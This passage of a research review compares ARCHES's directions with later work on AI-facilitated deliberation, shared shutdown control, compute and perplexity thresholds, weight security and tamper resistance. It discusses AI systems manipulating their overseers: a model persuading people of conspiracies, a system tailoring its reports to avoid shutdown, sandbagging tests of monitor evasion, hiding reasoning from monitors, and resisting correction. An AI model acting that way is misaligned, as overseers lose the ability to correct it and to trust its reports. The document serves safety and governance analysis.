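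In the first experiment, Costello and colleagues also changed one feature of the conversation at a time. Telling the model to inform people instead of persuading them made no detectable difference, and neither did telling participants that the model would try to change their minds. But when the model had to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument, confidence fell by only 3.8 points. In the second experiment, a single message tailored to the participant's reasons had about four-fifths of the effect of a whole conversation, but the facts do seem to need tailoring. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) reports that conversations lowered belief in theories about two recent shootings by about 7 points, while a fixed list of information lowered it by only about a point more than an irrelevant chat did.

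The method promotes false beliefs almost as well as it corrects them, so overseers can't rely on it to favour the truth. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, recruited people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory. A version of GPT-4o without safeguards lowered belief by 12.1 points when told to argue against the theory and raised it by 13.6 when told to argue for it. People rated the model that misled them as more collaborative and its arguments as stronger. The standard GPT-4o argued for the conspiracy theories just as readily and about as effectively.

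When the researchers told the standard model to use only accurate arguments, it became roughly two-thirds less effective at promoting the theories, while its effectiveness at debunking them hardly changed. A newer model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote them. Critch and Krueger had called research on moderating disagreements "dual purpose" because the same knowledge could help someone manipulate beliefs, and these experiments support their concern.

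Conspiracy theories are also an easy case, because a model can draw on a large public record that contradicts most of them. But overseers who disagree about whether a new AI system is safe may have little evidence, and the assistant helping to settle the disagreement may be closely related to the system they are judging.

### The Habermas Machine

The best-known system for helping groups agree is the *Habermas Machine*, which Google DeepMind researchers named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it with 5,734 people in Britain. Usually five people at a time considered a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and they never spoke to each other directly:

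1. Each person privately writes a short opinion.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements from these opinions.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings as if they were votes in an election, and the top drafts go to the group.
5. The members rank these drafts themselves, and each writes a criticism of the winner.
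6. The system drafts revised statements using the criticisms, and the group votes again.

To compare the machine with people, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly picked one member of each to mediate. These mediators received training and could earn a bonus for each statement their group preferred. The groups preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. This is a modest lead over amateurs, and the experiment didn't test the machine against an experienced diplomat.

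The discussions also raised agreement by about 8 points on average. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the percentages for and against a position, so a group split 80 to 20 scores 60. In one set of groups, the share that was unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement did not rise among people who only read and rated one another's opinions. It did seem to rise when a human mediator's statement won, so the benefit may come from mediation, whether by a human or an AI.

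Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and the machine gave their opinions a weight of 0.29 in its first statements and 0.36 in its revised ones, so it did not simply side with the majority. In a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the British population, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, while views on Brexit did not change.

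Nobody can say whether those shifts were towards the truth, since most of the questions were partly about values. The assembly left out the expert testimony that usually informs such events, and the machine does not check facts. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that ill-informed opinions may lead to an ill-informed statement. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) accordingly describes the machine as a tool for people who are already informed. If five overseers all wrongly believed that a system had no internet access, the machine would give them a clear, fair statement of that false belief, and all five would endorse it.

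Critch and Krueger warned that a service which pushed too hard for agreement would produce *groupthink*, in which members adjust their beliefs to match the group's. Philosophical critics have also objected to consensus as a goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises an argument by Volpe that Habermas never wanted deliberation to aim at consensus, so a machine named after him that optimises for consensus may conflict with his ideal.

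### Testing for truth as well as agreement

Researchers need a question with a known answer to test whether a facilitator helps groups get things right. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) used one in which the decisive evidence is divided among the group's members, much as in the example of the two coins. Groups of three had to choose the best of three candidates for a university post. All three members saw the same four ratings of each candidate, and each member also saw two ratings that the others did not. Each member's information favoured a different candidate, so the group could identify the best one only by pooling their information.

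Some groups had a language model as facilitator. It summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members, and argued for an alternative when the group seemed to be agreeing too soon. It did not have the candidates' ratings, so it could not give away the answer. Of the 46 groups without a facilitator, 15 chose correctly. With a facilitator, 26 of 46 did, whether it wrote to the whole group or to each member privately.

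This is the most encouraging result for Direction 23, but part of the gain may come from more agreement rather than more insight. A group counted as correct only if all three members voted for the best candidate, and groups with a facilitator were much more likely to vote unanimously, whichever candidate they chose. The facts that members shared are better evidence of insight. Groups without a facilitator revealed an average of 1.7 private facts about the best candidate, compared with 2.3 when the facilitator wrote to the whole group. Groups with private facilitators revealed 1.9, but the difference from groups without a facilitator may be due to chance. An earlier experiment, *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025), also found that groups shared more facts with an AI facilitator than with a human one or none.

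Facilitators can also influence a decision without improving it. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 879 people in groups of three discussed how to divide real money among charities. AI facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, but they shifted some charities' shares by up to 5.5 percentage points. Participants still preferred having a facilitator, mostly because they thought it made the discussion more inclusive, although the transcripts showed that participation had not become more equal.

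A shift of 5.5 points in a charity budget is small, but people trusted the process more under the same conditions in which the facilitator was steering them. This is worrying for a committee that oversees a powerful AI system, because its members could not rely on their impressions to tell whether their facilitator was neutral. The committee would need to compare its decisions with those of similar groups that had no facilitator. That comparison is easy in a study with hundreds of paid volunteers but nearly impossible with one committee.

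Direction 23 is *absorbed*, with partial fit. Researchers have built and tested the kind of service Critch and Krueger described, and the facilitator that argued against early agreement was a direct defence against groupthink. But they have tested it on members of the public, who had no power over the outcome beyond a bonus or a donation.

### Direction 22: modeling human committee deliberation

A committee's instructions always leave something out. Critch and Krueger wanted a system to fill the gaps by working out what the committee would have decided in a much longer meeting. Knowing what each member wants is not enough, because members persuade one another and some have more authority than others. Critch and Krueger suggested fitting an existing model of multi-agent interaction to a committee's past behaviour and using it to predict future decisions.

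The Habermas Machine does part of this when it predicts how people will rank its drafts. But it gives every member an equal vote, and it predicts how they would vote now, not how a discussion would change their minds. Tessler and colleagues also noted in their 2026 paper that language models may misjudge the preferences of people who write in non-standard English. They suggest letting participants see and correct the predictions.

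*Habermolt* (2026) goes further and has AI representatives deliberate for people, on the grounds that human attention has become the bottleneck. A mediator like the Habermas Machine can combine thousands of opinions, but people still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. This is a sensible concern for a city that wants to consult all its residents, but a poor reason to replace a committee of overseers, since their attention to the AI system is the protection they provide.

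Critch and Krueger also warned that a model of a committee would make the committee easier to manipulate. Such manipulation might take little extra work, because the Habermas Machine already searches many drafts for the one most likely to win approval. If an AI system under oversight searched versions of its own progress report in the same way, the committee would receive the version most likely to keep the system running. Direction 22 is *absorbed*, with partial fit.

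### Direction 24: resolving planning disagreements

Sometimes discussion does not settle a dispute, and the stakeholders need a plan they can all accept while they still disagree. Critch and Krueger distinguished between stakeholders who want different things and those who believe different things.

*Generative Social Choice* (2023) presents a theory for handling differences in what people want. It treats statements as candidates in an election, except that a language model can write new candidates during the count. The model must predict how much a given person would agree with a given statement, and write a statement that a given set of people would agree with as much as possible. A voting rule then uses these outputs to pick a short list of statements that represents everyone in proportion.

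*Justified representation* is one standard of proportional representation. Suppose five statements will represent 100 people, so that each stands for 20. If any 20 people could all agree on some statement, then at least one of them must agree with one of the five. So a minority of 20 who share a view can't be shut out altogether, as they could be if the majority chose all five statements.

The original proof assumed that the model answers perfectly. *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (2025) gives guarantees for answers that are only approximately right, and for lists with a limit on their total length. In one application, researchers produced five statements to represent the American public's views on how far chatbots should adapt to their users. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Saffron Huang and colleagues asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for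 a chatbot, then trained a language model to follow the resulting rules.

Unlike most research on deliberation, these projects concern the control of AI. But they consult citizens once, before training, whereas a committee of overseers must keep making decisions as a system runs. A list of five statements also preserves the disagreement instead of resolving it. This reports people's views accurately and avoids pressuring them to agree, but a system that controls a power grid can carry out only one plan at a time.

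For differences in belief, ARCHES relies on a theorem from *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017). The economist John Harsanyi had earlier shown that if Alice and Bob share the same beliefs, a machine serving them both should give each person's interests a fixed weight and maximise the weighted total. Critch and Russell proved that when the two have different beliefs, fixed weights can leave both worse off, in each person's own judgement, than they need to be.

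In their example, Alice and Bob have a robot that will divide a cake nobody has seen yet. Each of them values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake is red, and Bob is 90% sure that it is green. Neither cares about the colour. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. Suppose they instead tell it to give Alice the whole cake if it is red and Bob the whole cake if it is green. Alice now expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, and so does Bob, so both prefer this bet to sharing.

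A robot with fixed weights cannot carry out this bet. With equal weights it will always cut the cake in half, because two halves are worth 40 in total and a whole cake is worth 30. Critch and Russell showed that the robot must change the weights as it learns. After seeing $o$, it should choose the action that maximises

$$w_A\,P_A(o)\,E_A + w_B\,P_B(o)\,E_B$$

where $w_A$ and $w_B$ are the starting weights, $P_A(o)$ is the probability that Alice gave in advance to what the robot has now seen, $E_A$ is how good she would expect the action to be for her, and the terms for Bob work the same way. If the starting weights are equal and the cake is red, Alice's interests count nine times as much as Bob's. Giving her the whole cake then scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, and cutting it in half scores 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 20 = 20, so she gets all of it. Whoever predicts better gains influence.

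Critch and Russell hoped that this would make shared systems more attractive. Two countries that each expect to be proved right might accept joint control of a powerful AI system instead of racing to build their own. ARCHES mentions under Direction 24 that people may stop caring about the truth once a machine can find plans that work around their disagreements. The rule also counters this side effect, because a stakeholder with false beliefs can expect to lose influence.

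The theorem assumes that the stakeholders know each other's beliefs, have stopped changing their minds, and will not interfere once the system is running. But a country that saw its influence shrink would have good reason to back out. An outsider who does not care who wins would see a bet that turns 40 units of benefit into 30. Nobody could collect on a bet about whether the system will kill everyone, which may be the most important disagreement between overseers.

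Of all the work in this category, the theorem comes closest to covering the people ARCHES describes, which is unsurprising because Critch co-wrote both. Critch's earlier solo paper, *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017), contains much the same result. Neither can count as work done after ARCHES. Direction 24 is *absorbed*, with partial fit, and the fit is much better when stakeholders' goals differ than when their beliefs do.

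### Direction 21: privacy for operating committees

Suppose a member of an oversight committee suspects that the AI system is misaligned. If she proposes to shut it down and the others vote against her, the system may learn of the proposal and make a later shutdown harder, so she may say nothing. Direction 21 is about giving the committee a way to discuss the system without its knowledge, as managers do when they review an employee.

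Locked rooms and encryption are the obvious first steps for keeping a committee's discussion private from the AI system it directs. Critch and Krueger added that AI developers have an advantage over ordinary cryptographers because they design the adversary, which here is the AI system itself. They suggested borrowing from research on fairness. A fair lending system should make the same decision about an applicant whatever her sex, even if it can work out her sex from other facts. An AI system could similarly be built to act the same way whether or not it has seen the committee's private discussion. However, the committee might then never notice a leak, because the system would not react to it. If the safeguard later failed, the system would have a large amount of private information to act on.

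Common practice is moving the other way. Córdova and colleagues designed their experiment around two trends: people are bringing AI assistants to meetings, and organisations are adding a shared assistant to their group chats. An AI facilitator has to read everything to help, so an oversight committee would lose its privacy if its facilitator ran on the model under review or could pass messages to it. The tools for Directions 22 and 23 therefore make Direction 21 more urgent.

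None of the deliberation research described here addresses this problem. The provisional verdict for Direction 21 is *dormant*. This verdict is less certain than the others because computer security is a large field and could contain relevant work that doesn't mention committees or ARCHES.

### Direction 25: shareable execution control

Direction 25 gives each stakeholder some control over the system in case they disagree, while the other directions in this category help them to agree. Critch and Krueger imagined two institutes that each worry about the risks the other might take with a new technology. Each could let the other control part of the technology's use.

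The simplest version is a program that will not run until several people have entered their passwords. A more flexible one is *secret sharing*, which splits a key into pieces so that some minimum number of holders can rebuild it. Suppose the key is 7. Someone draws a sloping line that crosses the vertical axis at 7 and gives each of three stakeholders a different point on it. Any two of them can draw the line through their points and read off the key, but one point alone doesn't rule out any possible key. ARCHES mentions *secure multi-party computation*, a broader family of methods that lets people calculate a joint result without showing each other their data. It also cites a 2018 proposal by Miljan Martic and colleagues to split a trained AI model into parts held by different owners.

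Choosing how many people must agree is harder than building the lock. Suppose five stakeholders share a system, and each one wrongly wants to stop it on 2% of days. In a real emergency, each has an 80% chance of noticing. If they judge independently, the results are as follows:

| Who can stop the system | Days with a needless stop | Chance of a stop in an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five | 9.6% | over 99.9% |
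| Any three together | under 0.01% | 94% |
| Only all five together | almost none | 33% |

Letting any three of the five overseers shut the system down together looks like the best rule, but the figures depend on the five judging independently. If groupthink leads them all to the same view, five overseers are little better than one. The value of a shared switch therefore depends on how well the committee deliberates, and a facilitator that produces agreement without insight could reduce that value. Critch and Krueger also warned that anyone who can shut down a system that society depends on can use the threat of doing so for blackmail.

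The clearest later proposal is in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), where Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues suggest that unlocking the chips for especially risky training runs should require the consent of several parties. They compare this to the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The proposal is close to what ARCHES described, and it concerns states and companies rather than citizens in general. However, it controls whether a system gets built, while Direction 25 is also about stopping one that is already running. Companies that require two employees to approve access to a model have a similar safeguard, but both employees belong to the same stakeholder.

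The provisional verdict for Direction 25 is also *dormant*. The cryptography is decades old and the idea has serious advocates, but it is still a proposal, far from a working system that rival institutions can each switch off. As with Direction 21, security engineers may have done relevant work under other names.

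## Oversight thresholds and security against modification

Shared control of an AI system does not protect people if one party can build a second system in secret or alter a copy of the first. ARCHES addresses both problems under multi/multi delegation, where many developers have their own systems. Direction 26 (capacity oversight criteria) covers when outsiders should be able to examine a developer's work. Direction 28 (reimplementation security) covers how to prevent people from changing a system in ways that endanger everyone else.

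### Direction 26: capacity oversight criteria

Some American farming regulations apply only to farms that store more than a certain amount of fuel. Critch and Krueger wanted similar limits for data, bandwidth and processing power, based on what a group would need to build prepotent AI. The limits would distinguish among work that is obviously safe, work that needs the developer's own precautions, work that needs an outside regulator, and work that nobody should do.

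Critch and Krueger suggested looking for these limits first in games, where researchers would measure how much computation a program needs to beat people or other programs. Researchers would then look for a theory that predicts, without a contest, which of two systems will dominate, and eventually apply it to AI and humanity. Critch and Krueger warned that such experiments might favour systems with a general tendency to dominate, and that malicious actors could learn from published results what to acquire.

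Legislators didn't wait for this theory. They chose *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) a developer uses to train a model:

| Rule | Threshold | What applies above it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | The developer must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and secure the model | In force |
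| US executive order of 2023 | 10²⁶ | The developer had to tell the government about its training, safety tests and security | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | The developer must publish information about the model and report critical safety incidents; companies with revenue over $500 million must also publish a safety framework | In force since January 2026 |

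New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, resembles California's law but does not take effect until 2027. In Europe, a developer can argue that a model above the threshold does not pose a systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it as posing one.

The standard estimate of training compute is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and $D$ is the number of tokens in the training data. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction, and about four more when the training program works out how to improve it.

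Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That gives 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³), or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is nearly four times the European threshold and well under the American ones. With the same data, Meta would have needed about 1.07 trillion parameters to reach 10²⁶ operations.

### What training compute misses

A developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts, so a regulator can act before the model exists, which is impossible with tests of a finished model. But the relation between training compute and capability keeps changing. Epoch AI explains that better software lets developers reach the same capability with less compute. A fixed threshold therefore allows stronger models every year.

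It also leaves out computation at run time. Llama 3.1 405B uses about 8 × 10¹¹ operations for each token it reads or writes, so processing 47 trillion tokens would take as much computation as its entire training, but would not change its position relative to the thresholds. This omission matters because models that reason at length before answering get much of their ability from run-time computation.

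The first of these problems had grown by late 2026. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said on 4 December that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10²⁶ operations, and many with considerably less. Some of these models advanced the frontier. McCandlish added that a rule relying on this threshold alone would miss some strong models, and that the Hugging Face incident had escaped regulation for this reason.

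backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other post-training. Some proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters would let researchers publish better algorithms, on the assumption that only monitored clusters are big enough to exploit them. backslashN warns that if frontier models need less computation than outsiders thought, smaller, unmonitored clusters could become dangerous sooner. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that because the claim is about "most" of the models, Anthropic's largest ones could have used more than 10²⁶.

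### Have developers settled just below the limit?

Critch and Krueger advised regulators to expect many developers to stay just below a published limit, because developers might treat it as drivers treat a speed limit. Many of the Claude models were well below 10²⁶, which McCandlish attributes to better algorithms, so McCandlish's disclosure doesn't confirm that prediction or show whether the limit works.

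Anthropic's lobbying is also evidence against deliberate avoidance, because a company trying to stay under the threshold would be unlikely to ask for a lower one. Anthropic called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has urged regulators to lower the threshold to 10²⁵. It believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, so it expects the change to newly cover more of its own models than of most other developers'.

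The European threshold doesn't seem to have deterred many developers either. As of June 2025, Epoch AI estimated that developers had trained more than 30 models above 10²⁵ operations, although some of these came before the Act. Compliance costs little compared with the value of a better model, so developers may have little reason to stay below the threshold. That could change if crossing it meant a long delay or a ban.

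A proper test for clustering would count the models just below and just above a threshold, before and after the threshold became law. Developers usually keep their training compute secret, so outsiders can't do this precisely. For now there is no good evidence of clustering. More efficient training has nevertheless given regulators the problem that Critch and Krueger foresaw, in which powerful models fall just outside the rules.

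### The dispute over perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers should instead compare models by *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model's *log-perplexity*, also called its pretraining loss, is the average of $-\ln p$ over a test text, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower values mean better predictions. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of about 0.69.

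*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the proposal's central passage, in which Pachocki writes that surprising new abilities mainly come from better prediction and expects "further transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. Under the proposal, developers would agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross it until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One possible milestone is a replacement for today's practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning.

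A perplexity threshold has advantages over a compute threshold. Perplexity falls when a better algorithm produces a better model with the same training compute. The measure also works regardless of how much of the research AI systems have done. Perplexity was also falling quickly at the time. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a trend to OpenAI's figures and found that log-perplexity had fallen by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since. At the new rate, OpenAI makes as much progress in about seven weeks as it used to make in a year.

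Another reason to use perplexity is its connection with the proposed milestone. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that models with lower perplexity can do more work without writing down their reasoning. If so, the limit would track an ability that makes the current method of monitoring fail.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan welcomes the idea of shared measures and calls loss an excellent research tool, but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

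The first drawback is that pretraining loss doesn't reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all have a loss of about 0.90, but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, about 0.876, but scores only 137. A limit of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

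Kaplan concludes that loss tends to give a lower bound on capability but no upper bound. This answers half of Critch and Krueger's question about which capacities are necessary for building prepotent AI and which are sufficient. A very low loss may be enough to show that a model needs oversight, but a higher loss can't show that the model is safe without it.

The history of the field supports Kaplan here. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. A perplexity limit would therefore have missed the acceleration in capabilities that Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates to April 2024, between the two releases. Epoch AI notes that the acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

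Kaplan's second objection is that developers could cheat by adjusting training so that the loss gets worse but the model does not. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It gives zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity on that text is infinite, however capable it is. Davidmanheim thinks perplexity is still harder to manipulate than most of the alternatives, though someone who knew the test text could easily sabotage it on purpose.

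Third, a limit on pretraining alone would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from what people intended. Anthropic uses thousands of simulated environments for this training. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), another Chinese news report, says the company has evidence that faulty environments contributed to some recent incidents.

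Average log-perplexity also depends on how a model splits text into tokens. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which makes each token easier to predict. Suppose one model splits a sentence into 12 tokens with an average log-perplexity of 0.70, and another splits it into 16 with an average of 0.525. Both totals are 8.4, so the two models predict the sentence equally well, but only the second would break a limit of 0.60. Dividing the total by the number of letters instead of tokens solves this. Companies would also have to use the same test text, which they don't at present.

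Ivanov estimated how much a perplexity limit would slow progress, using 19 open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download. Among models with equal perplexity, scores on the capabilities index rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open-weight models overall. If the same is true of the leading companies, a limit would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts the result would carry over exactly, since companies under a limit would put more effort into whatever it didn't cover. Kaplan's example of GPT-4o and o3, which were less than a year apart and differed by 22 points at the same loss, suggests how much that effort could matter.

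OpenAI and Anthropic disagree less than the exchange suggests. Pachocki's proposal already mentions "other measurements", and OpenAI staff quickly said the proposal was not a specific rule. Kaplan would keep loss as a measure and add three others: the finished model's general capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the companies would check the figures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds how well people oversee AI agents and how a company divides its computing power.

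These additions would catch progress that loss misses, but a model that recognises a test of whether it can evade monitoring could do badly on purpose. Pretraining loss is less vulnerable to this because developers calculate it before reinforcement learning has taught the model to pursue tasks. A rule that applied stricter oversight when any measure crossed its limit would be harder to get around than a compute threshold or a perplexity limit alone, but it would also stop more harmless models.

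Direction 26 is *absorbed*, with partial fit. Laws now use measurable thresholds to trigger oversight, as Critch and Krueger wanted, but the oversight is mostly developers' own tests and reports. No threshold in the table marks a fourth tier of work that nobody may do. The EU AI Act bans some uses of AI, such as social scoring, but the ban doesn't depend on training compute. The thresholds are also not based on any account of what prepotence requires, and Llama 3.1 405B crossed the European one without being close to prepotent.

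The policy seems to have developed independently of ARCHES. Thresholds are common in business regulation, as the farming example shows, and training compute was an obvious measure because developers can calculate it in advance. Pachocki's article links its call for shared safety measures to an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about pacing frontier AI development. ARCHES may have had some indirect influence, but nothing here suggests that it did.

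### Direction 28: reimplementation security

In Critch and Krueger's story for this direction, Bob can make large payments from his employer's bank account. His employer hopes that nobody can make him misuse this power by slipping him a drug that clouds his judgement. The AI equivalent of drugging Bob is modifying a well-behaved system so that it behaves badly.

Two kinds of people could modify a model, and they call for different defences. A thief steals its *weights*, the parameters set by training, from a company that meant to keep them private. A lawful holder downloads weights that the developer has published. Most changes by lawful holders are harmless or useful. Centaur, for example, is a modified version of an open Llama model. But protection against theft does not stop a lawful holder with bad intentions, because the developer has already made the weights public.

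ARCHES proposes three measures. The first is to obfuscate a dangerous system's code before releasing the system to the public, so that people can use it but not understand or alter it. This suited software whose important parts were written by programmers. In a language model, the important part is the weights, which are hard to understand even without obfuscation, but people can change the model's behaviour without understanding them.

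Companies achieve the same thing more simply by keeping the weights on their own computers and letting customers send requests over the internet. Customers never have the weights, so they can change the model only in ways the company allows. This protects the public as long as the weights stay on the company's computers.

### Protecting weights from theft

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, define five levels of protection against theft by the attackers each should stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 2 professionals looking for easy targets, level 3 criminal groups and insiders, level 4 most operations by the most capable states, and level 5 the operations those states care about most. A company can use these levels to state which attackers it expects to stop, which is much more useful than saying that its security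 is strong.

Google DeepMind has used these levels in its safety framework. Anthropic has its own standard, which it tightened in May 2025 when it released Claude Opus 4. The stricter standard was meant to stop well-resourced criminals, but Anthropic did not claim it would stop the most sophisticated states. Under this standard, two people must approve access to the model weights, and the company limits how fast data can leave its secure systems.

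The speed limit works because a model's weights are far larger than its ordinary answers to customers. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. If no more than 1.25 megabytes a second can leave the secure system, a thief needs more than 18 days to copy the model, which gives the company time to notice.

These controls closely resemble ARCHES's second measure, letting a large staff run experiments and make changes without letting them read the full source code. Companies now also restrict access to the weights, since researchers can usually experiment on a model through an internal service without receiving a copy. Critch and Krueger, however, were more concerned with staff who might rebuild a system unsafely than with foreign spies.

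The third measure is hardware monitoring. Critch and Krueger wanted access to computers powerful enough to reverse-engineer a nearly prepotent system to be closely monitored and, in many cases, limited. The 2023 order required companies to report very large computing clusters, but that requirement ended with the order. Changing a model usually takes far less computation than training one, so monitoring only huge clusters will miss most modifications.

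European guidance has a similar gap. As a rule of thumb, someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, which is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations for Llama 3.1 405B. This spares small companies a lot of paperwork, but modifications that use less compute can also be dangerous.

### Models that anyone may modify

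The value of protecting weights depends on how soon someone publishes an equally good model. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on 3 December the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. In October, Epoch AI had put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

So even perfect security for a newly released model keeps its level of ability out of general circulation for perhaps only three to seven months. That could be long enough to fix the software flaws the model can find. The delay is longer for models that companies use only internally, because it starts before release. The lowest point on Anthropic's loss curve, for instance, comes from an internal system.

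The remaining option is to build safeguards that survive modification. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues trained models to keep their safeguards when someone tries to remove them. Later that year, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues re-examined this defence and another, and found that small changes to the tests could make both look much weaker. Tests cover only some of the attacks that a defence has to withstand.

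*Deep Ignorance* (2025), by Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues, instead filters text about dangerous biology out of the training data, so that the models never learn it. The filtered models resisted attempts to put the knowledge back far better than models with safeguards added after training, and their other abilities hardly suffered. But filtering doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information it gets elsewhere. It is also much harder to apply to a skill such as programming, where the same knowledge is used to repair systems and to attack them.

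Tamper resistance can also make systems less safe. Critch and Krueger warned that a powerful, incorrigible system might use these techniques to stop people from correcting its code. A milder version could arise without bad intentions if a developer published a model that resisted modification and users then found a dangerous fault in it. Secrecy also hinders outside researchers, who need access to weights to study a model's internals. Much of the work on sycophancy and transparency has relied on open weights.

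Direction 28 is *absorbed*, a category that fits theft well but modification by lawful holders poorly. Weight security grew out of ordinary computer security, which ARCHES also drew on, and the RAND levels classify attackers in terms familiar to banks and defence contractors. Companies had commercial reasons to protect their models before anyone raised extinction risk with them. Those reasons don't extend to models that a company decides to give away, and this is where the least progress has been made.

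## Norms, social contracts and equilibria that keep a place for humans

An AI system can displace people even if no one steals it or tampers with it. Employers and customers may find, one task at a time, that they do better without those people. Direction 29 (human-compatible equilibria) is about this danger, and Critch and Krueger introduce it with a story about a blog.

Alice runs a small business and writes a blog to attract clients. Her competitors hire firms that study how Google ranks pages and design blogs to rank highly. Alice hires one too, at first only for the layout. She still falls behind, so she lets the firm choose her headlines. Eventually the firm writes whole posts for her, imitating those of more successful companies. Alice had a good reason to agree to each step, but she no longer writes her own blog.

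An *equilibrium* is a situation in which nobody has a reason to change what they are doing. Direction 29 is a search for human roles that would be part of an equilibrium, unlike Alice's role as a writer.

### Changing a move and replacing a player

In a *Nash equilibrium*, no player would do better by changing their own move while the others keep theirs. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, use these scores:

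| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates | 2 each | −1 for the first, 3 for the second |
| First player defects | 3 for the first, −1 for the second | 0 each |

Defecting scores one point more whatever the other player does. Both players therefore defect and get 0, although both could have had 2.

In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz described games in which each player submits a computer program instead of choosing a move directly. Each program reads the other's code before it makes a move. The programs are in *program equilibrium* if neither player would do better by submitting a different one.

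The simplest cooperative example is CliqueBot, which cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Two CliqueBots score 2 each. In the original game, a player could score 3 by defecting while the other cooperates, so mutual cooperation is not a Nash equilibrium. In the program game, she can defect only by submitting a different program, which makes the remaining CliqueBot defect too and leaves her with 0. Mutual cooperation is therefore a program equilibrium.

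Critch and Krueger chose program equilibrium for Alice's problem because it lets us ask whether anyone would gain by replacing her with something else, whereas a Nash equilibrium lets us ask whether she should write a different headline.

### Cooperation by proof

CliqueBot is fragile, because adding a single space to one copy ends the cooperation. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies a sturdier program called DUPOC, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". DUPOC searches for a mathematical proof, at most $k$ characters long, that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and otherwise defects.

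Two DUPOCs seem bound to fail to cooperate, because each cooperates only after proving that the other will, which depends on the other's proof about the first, and so on. When Critch presented the puzzle to about 100 computer science graduate students and academics, around 95% guessed that the proof search would run out and the programs would defect.

In fact they cooperate, as long as $k$ is large enough. In outline, the argument goes like this:

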